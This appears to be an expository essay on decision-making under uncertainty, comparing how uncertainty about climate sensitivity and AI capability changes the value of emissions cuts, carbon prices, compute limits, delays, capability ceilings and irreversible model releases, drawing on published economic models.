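The amount of warming that an emissions cut prevents depends on climate sensitivity, *S*. Eventual warming is roughly *S* × *F*, where *F* is the forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, scaled so that doubling carbon dioxide gives *F* = 1. A given cut in *F* prevents more warming if *S* is high. The world is also hotter in that case, so each degree prevented would have done more damage.

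The harm from one more unit of forcing is the derivative of *D*(*SF*) with respect to *F*:

marginal harm of forcing = *S* × *D*′(*SF*)

Uncertainty about *S* raises the expected value of this expression if it is convex in *S*. Differentiating once with respect to *S* gives *D*′(*SF*) + *SF* *D*″(*SF*), and differentiating again gives the condition

2*F* *D*″(*SF*) + *SF*² *D*‴(*SF*) ≥ 0

Quadratic damages meet this condition, because *D*″ is positive and *D*‴ is zero, and so does every power function of *T* with an exponent of 1 or more. With a power function, a 10% cut in forcing prevents the same share of expected damage however uncertain the sensitivity is, so the benefit of the cut rises in proportion to expected damage. With Annan's function, the cut prevents 19% of expected damage. That is worth 0.49% of GDP if sensitivity is certain to be 3°C, and 0.70% if it is equally likely to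 be 1°C or 5°C.

The condition can fail where damages level off. In Freeman and colleagues' damage function, damage is convex up to about 8.7°C of warming, but the marginal harm of forcing is convex in sensitivity only up to about 5.8°C. Between those temperatures, a small spread in sensitivity raises expected damage but lowers the benefit of cutting emissions.

### Missing a temperature target

In Part II of their 2014 study, Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated efforts to keep warming below a limit such as 2°C. They found that greater uncertainty makes a given effort more likely to fail, though the effect was weaker when emissions were lower. They took this result, together with their earlier one on expected damage, to mean that any appeal to uncertainty implies a stronger need to cut emissions.

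A target is a threshold, so the finding applies to plans that would probably succeed. Even for those plans, a higher chance of failure does not always make further cuts more valuable. Suppose warming under a plan has a normal distribution with a mean of 1.9°C. Raising the standard deviation from 0.2°C to 0.4°C raises the chance of exceeding 2°C from 31% to 40%. But lowering the mean by 0.1°C reduces that chance by only 9 percentage points with the larger standard deviation, compared with 15 with the smaller one. If the plan's mean is instead 1.6°C, the same cut reduces the chance by 5 points with the larger standard deviation and 2 with the smaller one.

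Their conclusion is easier to defend for a government that has already decided what chance of failure it will accept. A government that accepts a 10% chance of exceeding 2°C must keep mean warming to at most 1.74°C if the standard deviation is 0.2°C, and to at most 1.49°C if it is 0.4°C. As long as the accepted chance is below one half, more uncertainty requires deeper cuts. The government must then keep to its limit however much the extra cuts cost.

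### What uncertainty adds to the price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton today. It is a marginal harm, so it is the right quantity for judging whether uncertainty justifies a higher carbon tax.

*Pricing Climate Risk* (Jensen and Traeger, 2021) derived a general formula for the uncertainty premium on this price and checked it against a version of Nordhaus's DICE model in which the planner knows that climate sensitivity is uncertain. If the planner is indifferent to risk, the paper's condition reduces to the one above. With quadratic damages and moderate risk aversion, uncertainty added about $16 per ton of carbon, or 26% of the price under certainty. With cubic damages, it added 76%. Most of the premium in the quadratic case came directly from the convexity of damages, and prudence contributed almost nothing.

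They also modelled random fluctuations in temperature. These make some years hotter but do not change how much warming another ton causes, so they resemble the fixed-amount case. The fluctuations added only about 24 cents. According to Jensen and Traeger, many older models that compare carbon taxes with emission quotas assume risk neutrality, quadratic damages and random fluctuations. Under those assumptions, uncertainty cannot change the best level of emissions.

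The 26% premium already accounts for governments responding to what happens. Jensen and Traeger later estimated that this flexibility lowers the premium by 16%. But the model assumes that warming is proportional to sensitivity even in the short run. If more sensitive climates take much longer to warm, as Roe and Bauman argued, the premium should be smaller.

In *The risk-adjusted carbon price*, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2021) modeled uncertainty about both the amount of carbon in the air and the climate's sensitivity to it. They estimated that damage grows with warming to the power of 1.56. Since warming rises less than proportionally with carbon in the air, damage is roughly proportional to the amount of carbon. Uncertainty about that amount then adds nothing to the carbon price, because each ton does the same damage regardless of the total. Uncertainty about sensitivity still raises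 the price, because sensitivity multiplies the damage from every ton.

When damage was instead quadratic in temperature, it grew with carbon to the power of 1.28. Marginal damage was concave in carbon, so uncertainty about the amount of carbon lowered the carbon price.

*The Climate Risk Premium* (Lemoine, 2021) found that uncertainty about warming, the losses it causes and economic growth together raise the social cost of carbon over 200 years by more than 20%. In an earlier draft, the increase was 35%, from $222 to $300 per ton of carbon dioxide. The separate effects of each source added up to only $34 of that $78. Much of the rest came from futures in which the climate is very sensitive and the economy is also very sensitive to the climate.

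The draft also answers Nordhaus's argument that cutting emissions is poor insurance because the hottest futures tend to be the richest. Rich futures have higher emissions, and each further ton traps less heat than the last, so another ton warms those futures less. But in the draft's model, every source of uncertainty raises the price only if relative risk aversion is above 1. Van der Ploeg and van den Bremer found that a positive correlation between economic and temperature shocks lowers the price under the same condition.

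Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, found that neither ambiguity nor aversion to it changes the best carbon policy much when the planner can learn.

### Which kind of prevention AI policy resembles

Uncertainty about AI capabilities can strengthen the case for one precaution and weaken the case for another, because precautions work in different ways.

A limit on training compute resembles a cut in emissions. Cotra describes capability as compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If that is right, the limit controls one factor, while the other is uncertain because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve. If harm grows in proportion to this product raised to any power above 1, uncertainty about algorithms makes a given percentage cut in compute more valuable. This assumes that the limit does not lead developers to find better algorithms.

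Delay could fall into either group. If capability advances at a known pace from an unknown starting point, a six-month delay subtracts a fixed amount of capability, so marginal harm has to be convex for more uncertainty to justify more precaution. If the pace is unknown, the delay subtracts more capability when progress is fast, and the weaker condition applies.

Suppose the delay subtracts a fixed amount from capability, and harm follows the S-shaped curve for a one-step attack. Harm is convex in capability up to a 50% success rate, but marginal harm is convex only up to 21%. Between those rates, a little more uncertainty about capability raises expected harm but makes the delay less valuable.

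The value of a safeguard that blocks a fixed share of harm rises in proportion to expected harm. For example, if restricting access to a model halves the harm at every level of capability, the restriction is worth half of expected harm.

Among precautions, a ceiling gains the most value from uncertainty. Suppose a regulator caps the capability of deployed systems at 5 on some scale, and harm equals capability. If capability is certain to be 4, the ceiling prevents nothing. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the ceiling prevents one unit of harm half the time. The ceiling's benefit is zero up to 5 and rises with capability after that, so it is convex even though harm is linear. Rules that apply only above a threshold can therefore become more valuable as uncertainty grows, even if harm never accelerates, but only if regulators can measure capability well enough to enforce them.

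Research that makes AI systems less misaligned may be worth more when their capability is uncertain. If harm is the square of capability times misalignment, and the research lowers misalignment by a fixed amount, its value depends on the expected square of capability, which rises with uncertainty about capability. Uncertainty about misalignment doesn't change the research's value.

### Waiting for better evidence

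People who oppose early action often argue that scientists will soon know more. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined when that prospect favours caution now. They compared two societies that consume a product over two periods. The product may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated. Both societies face the same risk at the start, but one will receive better evidence before the second period.

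Better evidence has two opposing effects on what that society should do today. It will be able to match later consumption to the true danger, which makes it better off on average and lets it worry less now. But it will also consume heavily after good news, so its future exposure becomes more variable, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues proved that the second effect can be relied on to win only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. With *v* for utility in the second period, the condition is

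−*v*‴/*v*″ ≥ 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

If relative risk aversion is a constant *γ* and consumption is *c*, the left side is (*γ* + 1)/*c* and the right side is 2*γ*/*c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is at most 1. When *γ* equals 1, better evidence has no effect on what to do today. In a numerical example with *γ* = 0.5, the most informative evidence considered cut first-period consumption from 10 units to 4. With *γ* = 2, it raised first-period consumption.

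In Lemoine's draft, by contrast, uncertainty raises the carbon price only if risk aversion, *γ*, is above 1. The models differ, and a planner could consistently accept both results, but no single value of *γ* makes both of them arguments for caution.

Irreversibility is a separate reason to consume less. If society cannot remove the toxic product once it has accumulated, consuming less today leaves more options for later. In the example with *γ* = 0.5, this constraint lowered consumption further, to less than 2 units. With *γ* = 2, irreversibility tended to lower consumption while the other effects tended to raise it, and the result depended on how good the evidence would be.

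For AI, the argument is clearest when developers cannot undo a release, as when they publish a model's weights. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit, including 1 in the first year. There is a one-in-four chance that it also does 32 units of harm, including 2 in the first year. After a year, a study will reveal whether the release is dangerous.

- If nobody can withdraw the model, releasing it now is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average.
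- Waiting for the study, and releasing only a safe model, is worth three quarters of 9, or 6.75.
- If the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after a year, releasing it now is worth 7.25.

The uncertainty is the same in all three cases. Waiting is much better than a permanent release but worse than one the developer can reverse.

Spending on precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues discuss the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that a society that builds expensive pollution controls cannot get its money back if the pollution proves harmless. If this matters more than the irreversibility of pollution, the prospect of better evidence favours waiting to spend on prevention.

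### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, a new technology offers faster productivity growth in many sectors but might prove harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. They call this path "convex", but the term describes adoption over time, not how harm varies with capability.

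In their model, if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth makes slower adoption optimal, because the possible losses grow along with the gains. This contradicts a common argument for speed. Firms that ignore part of the damage to others adopt too quickly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best remedy in the model may be a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

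To use such a policy, regulators need to know how large the damages could be. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that the recommended policy depends on damage thresholds, and ask how anyone would estimate the damages. Analysts may not have imagined some of the possible AI disasters, whereas with a new drug, doctors usually know what can go wrong and have to find out how often. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each.

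Gans (2024) disputes the case for delay, arguing that it depends on how people learn about AI's harms. Waiting is useful if the harms become clear with time alone. But if people learn about them mainly by using AI, delay postpones the evidence as well as the harm, and faster adoption can be better, especially if society can reverse it. In a commentary, Gans recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them, and reforms that make adoption easier to undo.

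This advice suits harms that appear at small scale, such as unfair hiring decisions or bad medical advice. It is less suited to a sudden loss of control at some capability threshold, because experiments below the threshold may reveal little about where it lies, and the first experiment that does reveal it could cause the loss of control.

### Counting the benefits

So far we have counted the gains from AI only as what delay would forgo, but like harm, they may grow at an increasing rate as capability rises. If *B* is the gain at each level of capability and *D* the harm, both in the same unit, a spread lowers the expected net gain only where *D*″ exceeds *B*″ on average. Suppose harm is the square of capability and gains are one and a half times that square. Harm is convex, so uncertainty raises expected harm, but it raises expected gains by more. Someone who expects explosive economic growth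 from very capable AI therefore can't conclude from convex harm alone that more uncertainty justifies more precaution.

Gains in income are not gains in welfare, though, and the difference can reverse the result. Charles Jones's 2024 model of growth and extinction risk shows how much depends on it. In a simple version, society uses AI for *T* years and then stops. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10% a year and the risk of extinction is *δ*, or 1% a year. The planner chooses *T* to maximise the chance of survival times the utility of the consumption reached:

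exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*))

Here *c*₀ is today's consumption, and Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. If *γ* is at least 1, this ratio rises as people get richer. The planner stops when it reaches *g*/*δ*, or 10.

With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With *γ* = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. With *γ* = 0.5, the planner never stops.

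The same model can show how uncertainty affects these choices. The table replaces the known growth rate with even odds of 0% or 20%, then the known risk with even odds of 0% or 2% a year. It assumes that the planner must choose *T* in advance and learns nothing along the way.

| Risk aversion *γ* | Growth and risk both known | Growth uncertain | Risk uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never stops | Never stops | Never stops |
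| 1 | 40 years | 40 years | Never stops |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

Because growth compounds, consumption is convex in the growth rate, so uncertainty about growth raises expected consumption. With logarithmic utility, however, utility is linear in the growth rate, so this uncertainty does not change the planner's choice. With *γ* = 2 or 3, utility is concave in the growth rate, and uncertainty about the benefits of AI roughly halves the time for which society should use it.

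Uncertainty about the risk has the opposite effect, because a constant but unknown hazard improves the chance of long-term survival. A planner with logarithmic utility never stops, because utility has no upper limit and there is an even chance that AI is safe. A planner with *γ* = 2 waits only about six months longer, because further growth adds little utility once people are richer.

Jones also considered an AI that both raises incomes and lengthens lives. Longer life does not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does, so even planners with *γ* of 2 or more may accept a substantial risk of extinction to gain longer lives.
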